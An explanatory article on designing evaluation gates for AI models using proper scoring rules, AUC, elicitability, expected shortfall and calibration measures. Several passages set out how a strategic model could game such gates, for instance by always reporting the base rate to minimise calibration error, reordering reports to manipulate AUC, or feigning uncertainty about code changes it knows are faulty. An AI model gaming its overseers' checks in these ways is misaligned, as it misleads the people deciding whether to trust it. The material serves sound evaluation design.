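| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without and with the method | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the method |
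|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The method reduced wrong answers for every model, but a developer who kept only changes that raised accuracy would have rejected it each time.

Tests of AI agents have the same fault. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a database task in AgentBench that is graded only on the final state of the table. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. The paper also cites a finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, so an agent can't lower its score by going ahead instead of declining.

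An agent can also score well by doing nothing, much as Finley would have. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An error penalty makes abstaining the better choice when a model's chance of being right is too low, but the model has to estimate that chance and act on the estimate. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the consistency method, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

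Smaller open models seem to barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The versions came from different stages of training, and all answered short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, every version scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate at the 0.75 threshold from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it, although the rule calls for more abstention at higher thresholds. A benchmark that reported only abstention rates would not distinguish the effect of the wording from an effect of the penalty.

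Some of the decisions were also inconsistent with each other. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold itself changes its estimate of being right. On average, the versions broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold.

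Terven and colleagues used the penalty as the reward for training Qwen3-14B, an open model, and found no consistent improvement. Each training run used only 504 questions, so longer training might work better. They had more success with a separate selector trained to estimate whether an answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if this estimate was above the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector let the system answer 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% when the system used the original model's own confidence instead. On a second set of questions, the selector still did worse than abstaining on every question.

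Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. He extracted the model's confidence that its answer was correct, adjusted it to match past results, and compared it with t. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat asking the models to follow the rule. With the external threshold, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, compared with 7% and 82% with the abstention line. At 0.75, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. When the adjustment was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to a different set of questions, the external threshold did worse than the abstention line.

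For a gate, it is therefore safer to ask the model for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule than to rely on the model to apply a cutoff. The company can then check how good the probability estimates are, which it can't do from answers and refusals alone.

### AUC and the order of the reports

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a cutoff because it scores only how an agent ranks the cases. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers a cutoff step by step and plots the share of positives above it against the share of negatives above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

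Suppose a model reports 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for four code changes, and the changes it gave 0.9 and 0.6 turn out to be sound. There are four ways to pair a sound change with a faulty one. The sound change has the higher report in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

Halving every report gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and the AUC is still 0.75. Reports of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 also keep the same order and AUC, but the average Brier score rises from 0.24 for the original reports to 0.46. If the company used AUC to decide whether to trust the model and then merged every change above 0.9, the model could get both faulty changes merged without lowering its AUC.

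The remaining question is whether AUC at least gives the agent a reason to rank cases honestly. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, showed that it doesn't always. In his counter-example an agent has to rank four cases and knows that one of three things will happen:

| What happens | Probability | AUC if cases 1 and 2 rank first, then 3, then 4 | AUC if case 3 ranks first, then 1 and 2, then 4 |
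|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2 are positive | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only case 3 is positive | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only case 4 is positive | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

Cases 1 and 2 are each positive with probability 1/2, and case 3 is positive with probability 7/16. The honest ranking puts cases 1 and 2 above case 3 and has an expected AUC of 31/48, or about 0.65. Moving case 3 to the top raises the expected AUC to 33/48, or about 0.69.

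AUC rewards distortion here because it divides the number of correctly ordered pairs by the total number of pairs, which depends on which cases are positive. If cases 1 and 2 are positive, there are four pairs, each worth a quarter of the score. If only case 3 is positive, there are three pairs, each worth a third. The agent therefore gains by ranking cases higher if they tend to be positive when there are few pairs. Without the division, this incentive disappears. The honest ranking puts about 2.44 pairs in the correct order on average, and the distorted one about 2.31. Byrne proved that an honest ranking is always best under this undivided count.

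AUC itself is safe if the number of positives is fixed in advance, which also fixes the total number of pairs, or if the agent believes the outcomes are independent. A contest on Kaggle met the first condition, since competitors knew that exactly half of the 8,960 outcomes were positive. Even under these conditions, AUC elicits only the honest order, not the probabilities.

Byrne considers independence somewhat unrealistic, because it means the agent could learn nothing about some cases from the outcomes of others. Code changes that rely on the same library, for example, may all fail together. He also calls his four-case example rather contrived, and a second example suggests that the gain from distortion may often be small. In that example, an agent must rank 100 cases and is unsure which of two models of the world is right. The honest ranking has an expected AUC of 0.496, and the reverse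 ranking has 0.504.

An agent can manipulate AUC much more if it learns each outcome before making its next report. It can then get a perfect AUC without any information about the cases, by placing each new case below every earlier positive and above every earlier negative. Whatever the outcome, all the positives still rank above all the negatives. For example, a model could report 0.5 for its first code change. If that change is sound, it reports 0.25 for the second, and if the second is faulty, it reports 0.375 for the third. A company that monitors a model over several weeks would be vulnerable to this manipulation if it pooled the reports into one AUC. It could prevent it by collecting all the reports before revealing any outcomes. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because it scores each report separately.

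### What AUC is good for

AUC is still a useful measure of discrimination, the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. If a model ranks code changes well but states probabilities that are all too high, its developer may be able to correct them with a simple adjustment, whereas a model that ranks changes at random has no information to recover. AUC distinguishes these two models, and it works on any output that ranks cases, including risk scores that were never meant as probabilities.

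Flores and colleagues show that the AUC of a calibrated model equals its accuracy averaged over a certain range of base rates. For each base rate, an evaluator reweights the data to imitate a population with that rate, adjusts the model's probabilities to match, and measures accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5. This average can be more informative than accuracy at a single base rate when, for example, a disease is rare in one hospital and common in another.

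They still criticize AUC. The model's own scores determine how much each base rate counts in the average, so two models tested on the same patients are averaged over different mixes of populations. The interpretation also assumes calibration, which AUC doesn't measure. In a public sample of intensive care records, Flores and colleagues found that predictions of death in hospital had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, even though they were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the white patients. The sample was too small to say whether this holds more widely, but a gate based only on AUC would have favored the predictions with the less reliable probabilities.

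Ranking measures are more informative once calibration has been established by other means. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that if two forecasters are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. So if one forecaster's ROC curve lies wholly above the other's, that forecaster has the lower expected loss for any relative weighting of false positives and false negatives.

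## Which quantities can be scored truthfully at all

The company may want to know whether a code change is correct and also how much damage it will do, measured, for example, by the hours engineers later spend on repairs. A full forecast would give a probability to every possible number of hours, but a gate usually compares one number with a limit. That number might be the average damage, the 99th percentile (which damage exceeds only 1% of the time) or the average damage in the worst 1% of cases. A suitable score can elicit a truthful report of the average or the percentile, but no score can do this for the average of the worst cases unless the agent also reports a second number.

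A *scoring function* computes a penalty from a reported number and the outcome. It is *consistent* for a quantity, such as the mean, if an agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the quantity's value under the agent's own beliefs. It is *strictly consistent* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) traces the idea of elicitability to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis and the term to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

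### Matching the score to the number

These are standard strictly consistent scores for three quantities, where r is the report and y is the outcome:

| Quantity | Penalty if y is above r | Penalty if y is below r |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (y − r)² | (r − y)² |
| Median | y − r | r − y |
| 99th percentile | 0.99 × (y − r) | 0.01 × (r − y) |

The expected squared error of a report r is the variance of the outcome plus (r − mean)², so it is lowest when r is the mean. The Brier score works for a probability for the same reason. The score for the 99th percentile is called the *pinball loss*. Raising the report by an hour lowers the loss by 0.99 if the damage is above the report and adds 0.01 to it if the damage is below. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the damage has a 1% chance of exceeding the report. Other percentiles need other weights, and equal weights give the median.

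Suppose a change has a 90% chance of causing no damage, an 8% chance of causing 10 hours of damage and a 2% chance of causing 200 hours. The mean is 4.8 hours, the median is 0 and the 99th percentile is 200. If the company asked for the expected damage but scored the answer by absolute error, the agent's best report would be the median, 0. Absolute error rewarded exaggeration in yes-or-no forecasts for the same reason, because an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has a median of 1.

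Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show how badly a mismatch can mislead. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. An "optimist" always reported 5, and a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a ratio) | Relative error |
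|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician did best only under squared error, the one score in the table that is consistent for the mean. The median was less than half the mean, so the pessimist's low reports had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician's. A statistician who knew absolute error would be used and reported the median would have averaged 0.86 on it.

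Percentage error is a particularly poor choice for a gate on harm. In this simulation, the best report under it was as close to zero as the rules allowed, and Gneiting warns that it tends to favor severe underestimates. Still, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys of businesses that he cites. He advises evaluators to tell forecasters in advance either which score they will use or which quantity they want.

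### A condition that some quantities fail

Osband found a condition that every elicitable quantity must meet. If the quantity has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for every mixture of them.

To prove this, suppose a scoring function is strictly consistent for the quantity, and distributions F and G both give it the value t. Now let a weighted coin choose between them, with probability λ for F and 1 − λ for G. An agent that doesn't see the coin and reports r has an expected score of

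λ × (expected score of r under F) + (1 − λ) × (expected score of r under G).

Reporting t minimizes both terms, and no other report minimizes either. So t is the single best report for the mixture, and because the scoring function is strictly consistent, the quantity's value for the mixture must also be t.

No score can elicit the variance alone. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, as does one that is certain to be 1, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. Any score that made 0 the best report in both certain cases would also make 0 the best report for the mixture.

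A quantity can pass the test without being elicitable. The mode, or most likely value, passes, but no scoring function is strictly consistent for it when outcomes are on a continuous scale.

### Asking for two numbers

For a yes-or-no outcome, the company can work around the problem by asking for the probability p and calculating the variance, p(1 − p), itself. For damage in hours, it has to ask for two numbers, the mean m and the mean of the squared damage q. It can score them together with

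(m − y)² + (q − y²)².

Each term is a squared error, so the agent does best by reporting both means truthfully. The variance is q − m², which is about 785 in the example above, where m is 4.8 and q is 808. The agent could also report the mean and the variance v, with v + m² replacing q in the formula. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, explain that this substitution preserves the incentive because (m, q) and (m, v) determine each other. The variance is therefore elicitable together with the mean.

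If an agent can report any pair of numbers, the company could weight the two terms differently without changing the agent's best reports. The weights matter if the agent's forecasting model is too simple to get both numbers right, as when a Poisson model forces the variance to equal the mean. In simulations by Hu and Kash, raising one weight moved the estimate of the target quantity steadily in one direction, and the best estimate often came from setting a weight to zero.

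Another solution is to collect two outcomes for each report. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, note that if y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected value of ½(y₁ − y₂)² is the variance. Scoring a single report by its squared error against ½(y₁ − y₂)² therefore elicits the variance.

An evaluator might get two such outcomes by running a model twice on the same task, but the independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose the agent thinks the model either always passes a task or always fails it, with equal probability. The two runs will agree either way, so the agent's best report is 0, although the variance of each run under the agent's beliefs is 0.25.

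A strictly proper scoring rule elicits a full distribution, from which any quantity can be calculated, so the practical question is how many numbers the agent has to report. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced this count, and *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) developed it into a general theory. The mean or any single percentile takes one number, and the variance takes two. A full distribution over 100 possible levels of damage takes 99, since the last probability follows from the others.

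The number of reports needed to elicit a quantity is meaningful only if the reports are restricted in some way. Otherwise an agent could encode a whole distribution in the digits of one real number, and every quantity would need only one report. Frongillo and Kash require that some function of the report and the outcome has an expected value of zero exactly when the report is right. For the mean, that function is y − r, where y is the outcome and r is the report.

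### The average of the worst cases

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. At the 90% level, x is 10.

Suppose one code change is certain to cause a loss of 10 hours, and another has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 20 hours and otherwise causes none. Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, is 10 hours for both, because the second change's loss is 20 hours in half of its worst cases and zero in the other half. In an even mixture of the two, the loss is 20 hours in 2.5% of cases and 10 hours in 50%. The worst 10% then consists of all the 20-hour losses and some of the 10-hour ones, so the expected shortfall is 12.5 hours. Expected shortfall therefore fails the mixture condition and is not elicitable alone.

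The two changes have different 90th percentiles, 10 hours and 0 hours, so mixing them changes which cases count as the worst. Fissler and Ziegel proved that the agent can report expected shortfall truthfully if it also reports the percentile where the worst cases begin. Earlier examples of quantities that are elicitable together, such as the mean and variance, could all be converted into quantities that are elicitable separately. Fissler and Ziegel's result disproved a conjecture that this was always possible.

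One suitable score, equivalent to a version recommended by Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, is

ln e + (1/e) × [v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α)].

Here α is the level, such as 0.9, v is the reported percentile, and e is the reported expected shortfall, which must be positive. The proof that truthful reports are best has two steps:

1. For any e, the agent wants the expected value of the square bracket to be as low as possible. Raising v by a small amount adds that amount and subtracts the same amount times P(y > v)/(1 − α). The two balance when the chance of exceeding v is 1 − α, so the best v is the true percentile. The bracket's expected value is then the percentile plus the average excess over it in the worst cases, which is the expected shortfall.
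2. If K is the expected value of the bracket, the agent's expected score is ln e + K/e. This is lowest at e = K, so the best e is the true expected shortfall.

The result requires a finite mean and a single well-defined percentile. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the two reports must also be judged together. An error in the percentile distorts the best report of the shortfall. For the change that has a 0.05 probability of losing 20 hours, an agent that wrongly reported the percentile as 10 would score best by reporting a shortfall of 15, although the true shortfall is 10.

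Some single numbers are elicitable and also respond to the size of extreme losses. One is the *expectile*, the best report under a squared error that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Nolde and Ziegel use one for which an underestimate counts 689 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. Expectiles are harder to explain to a decision-maker than an average of the worst cases, and risk managers have used them much less. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) proposes other risk measures designed to be elicitable.

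### The Basel dispute

Bank regulators faced this problem. Banks may use their own models to forecast losses, and the forecasts help determine how much capital they must hold. Regulators check the models by *backtesting*, which means comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed.

The international standards known as the Basel rules relied on *value at risk* at the 99% level, which is the 99th percentile of losses. Value at risk stays the same even if every loss beyond it becomes ten times larger. In 2014, the Bank for International Settlements proposed using expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which depends on the size of those losses. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

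Gneiting had already shown that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and he wrote that it was unclear how to assess and compare forecasts of it. This led to a debate about whether banks could backtest the new measure.

Acerbi and Székely replied that elicitability is irrelevant to testing a single model. For value at risk at the 99% level, losses should exceed the forecast on about 1% of days, or 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. If they exceed it far more often, the regulator can reject the model without a scoring function. Expected shortfall has similar tests. For example, on days when the loss exceeds the value at risk, it should equal the forecast shortfall on average.

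Elicitability matters for deciding which of two models forecasts better. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated returns whose average changed from day to day. One model used each day's average, and the other used only the overall distribution of returns. The second model passed the standard tests because its forecasts were correct given the limited information it used. Those tests assess one model at a time, so they could not show that a better model was available.

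Pass-or-fail statistics can also rank forecasters wrongly. Nolde and Ziegel simulated 5,000 days of losses and compared a forecaster who knew the process with three who extrapolated from recent losses:

| Forecaster | Days with a loss above the 99% forecast | Average consistent score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the process | 1.08% | 0.0275 |
| Uses the last 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 |
| Uses the last 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 |
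| Uses the last 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 |

The forecaster using 1,000 days came closest to the target of 1%, but the consistent score correctly gave first place to the forecaster who knew the process. With 95,000 days, the count of exceedances did too, but the corresponding statistic for expected shortfall still ranked one of the extrapolators first.

Nolde and Ziegel warn that such tests encourage a bank to choose the model that requires the least capital among those that pass. They applied six methods to 10,920 days of returns on the NASDAQ stock index, and two passed the basic test for value at risk. A bank that wanted to hold less capital would have picked the one whose average forecast was 1.3% lower, even though its score was slightly worse.

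They recommend a second stage for models that pass the first test, in which the regulator would use a consistent score to compare the bank's model with a standard model. The bank's model passes if it is significantly better, fails if it is significantly worse, and otherwise needs further investigation. Fissler and colleagues noted in 2015 that requiring a significant improvement moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the bank, much as drug firms must show that a new medicine works. Their comparison using the joint score passed the informed model in 87% of 10,000 simulated years and never failed it.

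The comparison is only as demanding as the standard model the regulator chooses. When a bank fails on the joint score, it can also be unclear whether its value at risk, its expected shortfall or both were wrong.

### Rare and severe AI failures

The same mathematics applies to an AI system if evaluators can measure harm on a numerical scale. Suppose each of a model's code changes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 hours of damage and otherwise causes none. The 99th percentile is 0, so a gate that limits the 99th percentile would accept the model even if the report were truthful. The expected shortfall at the 99% level is 10,000 hours. A gate that limits expected shortfall would therefore be much stricter, but evaluators would also have to ask for the percentile and score the two together. If the possible harms are so extreme that their mean is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite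 too, although the percentiles still exist.

Giving severe outcomes extra weight in the score changes which report is best. Gneiting showed that multiplying a consistent score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score consistent for a different quantity.

A consistent score also cannot make up for a lack of data. In 100 of these code changes, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophic failure never occurs. When it doesn't occur, an agent that reports a percentile of 0 and a shortfall of 1 hour gets a better joint score than one that truthfully reports 0 and 10,000 hours. The truthful agent has the better expected score, but a company that ran this comparison once would usually pick the untruthful agent.

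## Calibration and sharpness, and why calibration error alone can be gamed

A poor Brier score doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too extreme or whether the model can't tell sound code changes from faulty ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two problems by splitting the average Brier score into three parts.

### Murphy's three parts

Group the cases by the probability that the agent reported. In a group where the report was r and a share f of the outcomes were 1, the average Brier score is

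f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the formula for the expected Brier score, with the observed frequency f in place of the agent's belief. Let b be the base rate over all the cases. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the average of f(1 − f) over the groups equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². Therefore

Brier score = average of (r − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

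The first part is the *calibration error*, which is zero if events happen exactly as often as the agent said they would. The second is the *resolution*, which is large if outcomes differ a lot between the agent's groups. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The last part, the *uncertainty*, is the score an agent would get by always reporting the base rate, and the agent's reports don't affect it.

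Suppose a model reports 0.8 for 50 code changes, of which 70% are sound, and 0.2 for another 50, of which 30% are sound. Its reports miss by 0.1 in both groups, and both groups differ from the base rate of 0.5 by 0.2. The table compares the model with two alternatives on the same 100 changes:

| Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
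| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for every change | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always reporting 0.5 gives perfect calibration but the worst Brier score of the three. The company also can't use that constant forecast to decide which changes to merge.

Replacing 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.3 is called *recalibration*. It can remove calibration error but can't add resolution, because it only changes the forecast given to each group. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure the loss that remains after recalibration. In their example, half the cases have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance, and a forecaster reports 0.5 for all of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, while one that reported each case's true chance would get 0.09. Recalibration can't close this gap of 0.16, because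 it would still give every case the same forecast.

They also warn that combining calibrated forecasters usually produces an uncalibrated one. Suppose half of all changes are sound, and two reviewers each rate the probability that a change is sound as either 0.8 or 0.2. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When both say 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the change is sound 94% of the time. A company that averaged several calibrated reviewers would have to recalibrate the result.

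Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score has a similar split. The penalty for misreporting replaces the squared differences, and the uncertainty is still the score for always reporting the base rate. For the model that reports 0.8 and 0.2, the log score is 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639. Bröcker also proved that better information never lowers resolution. If one forecaster could imitate another's forecasts by adding random noise to its own, the first has at least as much resolution under every one of these scores. Its total score may still be worse if its calibration is poor enough.

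### Estimating the parts when every report is different

Murphy's split works badly if a model reports a different probability for every change, such as 0.712 for one and 0.684 for the next, because each group then contains a single case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Evaluators usually respond by pooling reports into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, but the result depends on which bins they choose. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review's warning that the arbitrary choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

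Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced a method that lets the data determine the groups. It assumes only that a higher report should never go with a lower chance of success, and it finds the best-fitting frequencies that satisfy this condition, a technique called *isotonic regression*. The procedure is short:

1. Sort the cases by report and treat each one as its own group.
2. If a group has a higher success rate than the next group up, merge the two.
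3. Repeat until the success rates never fall as the reports rise.

Suppose a model reports 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 for four changes, of which only the second and fourth are sound. The success rates start as 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are out of order, so they merge into a group with a rate of 0.5, and the recalibrated reports are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The Brier score is 0.2425 for the original reports, 0.125 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the base rate. The calibration error is the improvement from recalibrating, 0.1175, and the resolution is the improvement of the recalibrated reports over the base rate, 0.125. With only four cases, much of both figures is luck, but neither can ever be negative, and the original Brier score always equals the base rate's score plus the calibration error minus the resolution.

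The solar flare forecasts show what the split can reveal. Uncertainty was 0.211 for all four forecasters, and small discrepancies in the sums are due to rounding:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 |

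The Korean and Dublin forecasts have similar Brier scores for different reasons. The Korean probabilities were close to the observed frequencies but differed little between days with flares and days without them. The Dublin forecasts separated those days better, but their probabilities didn't match the observed frequencies as well. On these data, recalibration would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.159 for Dublin but only to about 0.177 for Korea. A gate based on calibration error would have ranked the Korean forecasts above the Belgian ones, even though the Belgian forecasts had the better Brier score.

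### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Sharpness* describes how far forecasts depart from the base rate. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can be sharp by reporting only 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore proposed that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

For yes-or-no outcomes, this principle agrees with the Brier score. A calibrated agent's reports equal the observed frequencies, so the spread of its reports around the base rate is its resolution. Its Brier score is then the uncertainty minus that spread, so the sharpest calibrated agent has the best score. Without calibration, sharper reports can score worse, as in the code example, where reporting 0.8 and 0.2 gives a worse score than reporting 0.7 and 0.3.

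Splitting a score into parts such as calibration and resolution helps a developer decide what to fix, but using the parts as separate gate metrics is risky. An agent can get perfect calibration by reporting the base rate for every case. If the evaluator groups cases by exact report, an agent can also get the highest possible resolution by making every report slightly different, because each case then forms its own group with an outcome frequency of 0 or 1. Isotonic regression blocks that trick, but an agent can still halve all its probabilities without losing resolution.

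Changing the weights of the parts also creates an incentive to distort the reported probabilities. Suppose an honest model states the true probabilities of 100 changes, using each of 20 values for five changes. By chance, the observed frequency in each group will differ from the stated probability, and this counts as calibration error. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2, the expected calibration error is 0.2/5 = 0.04. The model could cut this to 0.2/50 = 0.004 by merging the changes into two groups of 50 and reporting each group's average probability.

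Merging gives no advantage under the full Brier score. Chance differences inflate the measured resolution as well as the calibration error, and the errors cancel exactly once a small effect on the uncertainty term is included. A gate that used calibration error alone, or counted it twice, would lose this cancellation and could reward the model for discarding information.

### Expected calibration error as a gate

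The usual calibration metric in machine learning is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It averages the absolute gap |r − f| over the groups, again weighting each group by its size. The model that reports 0.8 and 0.2 has an ECE of 0.1. Evaluators nearly always compute ECE with bins, as Damani and colleagues did with their ten confidence bands.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE can give an honest agent a very poor score. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent knows and reports each one. No two reports are equal, so without bins each case is its own group. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so it differs from the report by at least 1/3. The average gap, which is the ECE, is about 0.48 however many cases are collected. An agent that always reports 0.5 has only one group, and its expected ECE is about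 0.04 for 100 cases and 0.013 for 1,000. Even an agent that always reports 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, gets a much lower ECE than the honest one.

An agent can game ECE without knowing the base rate. It can work out its reports as usual, then submit their average for every case. Whatever the outcomes, this can't raise its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when all the cases are in one group. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same trick works on other standard calibration measures.

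Bins reduce the honest agent's disadvantage but don't remove it. With ten bins and 1,000 cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest agent has an expected ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone, while an agent that always reports 0.5 has about 0.01. More bins widen this gap. A company that approved only agents with an ECE below 0.02 would tend to reject the honest agent and accept the one that always reports 0.5, even though only the honest agent can tell the cases apart.

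### An approximately truthful measure

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the search for a calibration measure without this flaw. It sets three requirements. A measure is *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. It is *complete* if the average error of accurate forecasts shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate, and *sound* if the average error of systematically wrong forecasts does not.

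Proper scores are truthful but not complete, because an agent that correctly reports 0.5 for fair coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many tosses it predicts. ECE and the other calibration measures surveyed were far from truthful.

Haghtalab and colleagues studied an agent that learns each outcome before making its next report, which allows subtler manipulation than always reporting the base rate. In their example, cases arrive in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second is certain to be 0, and the third is certain to be 1. An honest agent reports 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin tosses won't come out exactly even, so the honest agent has some calibration error.

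A strategic agent also starts each block with 0.5. If the toss gives 1, the agent reports 0.5 for the second case, which it knows will be 0, and 1 for the third. If the toss gives 0, it reports 0 for the second case and 0.5 for the third, which it knows will be 1. Exactly half of the cases with a report of 0.5 then turn out to be 1, so the calibration error is zero. A model that reviewed code in this way would report being unsure about changes it had already identified as faulty.

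Their remedy starts from the *smooth calibration error*, an existing measure. An evaluator gives each report a weight between −1 and 1, with similar weights for similar reports, and adds up the weighted differences between outcomes and reports. The smooth calibration error is the highest total that any allowed weights can produce. Because similar reports get similar weights, a tiny change in a report changes the error only slightly.

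Haghtalab and colleagues compute this error on a random subset of the cases and average over all possible subsets. The strategic agent's plan no longer works, because it relies on each coin toss and its partner canceling out, and half the time a random subset contains only one of the two. The strategic agent's errors are then about the same size as the honest agent's.

This measure is complete, sound and approximately truthful, meaning that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve. Some strategies may therefore do better than honesty. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) applies the same subsampling idea to a measure designed to reflect the losses of people who act on the forecasts.

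### The averaged two-bin error

Exact truthfulness is possible if the agent submits all its reports before learning any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose uses just two bins. It picks a boundary q between 0 and 1, puts the reports below q in one bin and the rest in the other, and adds up r − y in each bin, where y is the outcome. It squares the two sums, adds them together and divides by the square of the number of cases, T. The *averaged two-bin error* is the average of the result over all boundaries:

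To compute ATB, choose a threshold q and split the T predictions into those below q and those at or above it. Within each group, sum the differences r − y between prediction and outcome, then square that sum. Add the two squares and divide by T². ATB is the average of this quantity over q.

For the model that reported 0.8 and 0.2, the differences add up to 5 in the first group and −5 in the second. A boundary outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8 puts all the cases in one bin, where the errors cancel, as they would with a fixed single bin. A boundary inside the range separates the two groups and gives an error of (25 + 25)/100² = 0.005. This range covers 60% of the possible boundaries, so the averaged two-bin error is 0.003.

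The argument for truthfulness takes three steps:

1. Consider one bin and let p be the true probability of each case. The expected square of a quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so the expected value of (Σ of r − y)² is (Σ of r − p)² + Σ p(1 − p).
2. Add up the bins. Every case is in exactly one bin, so the p(1 − p) terms have the same total however the agent's reports divide the cases.
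3. Only the (Σ of r − p)² terms are left for the agent to influence. They are never negative, and they are all zero if the agent reports the truth. This holds for every boundary, so it also holds for the average.

Ordinary binned measures fail at the second step. The squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared sum by the number of cases in that bin, so the contribution from chance grows with the number of occupied bins, and an agent gains by merging bins. The two-bin error instead divides by T², regardless of how many cases each bin contains.

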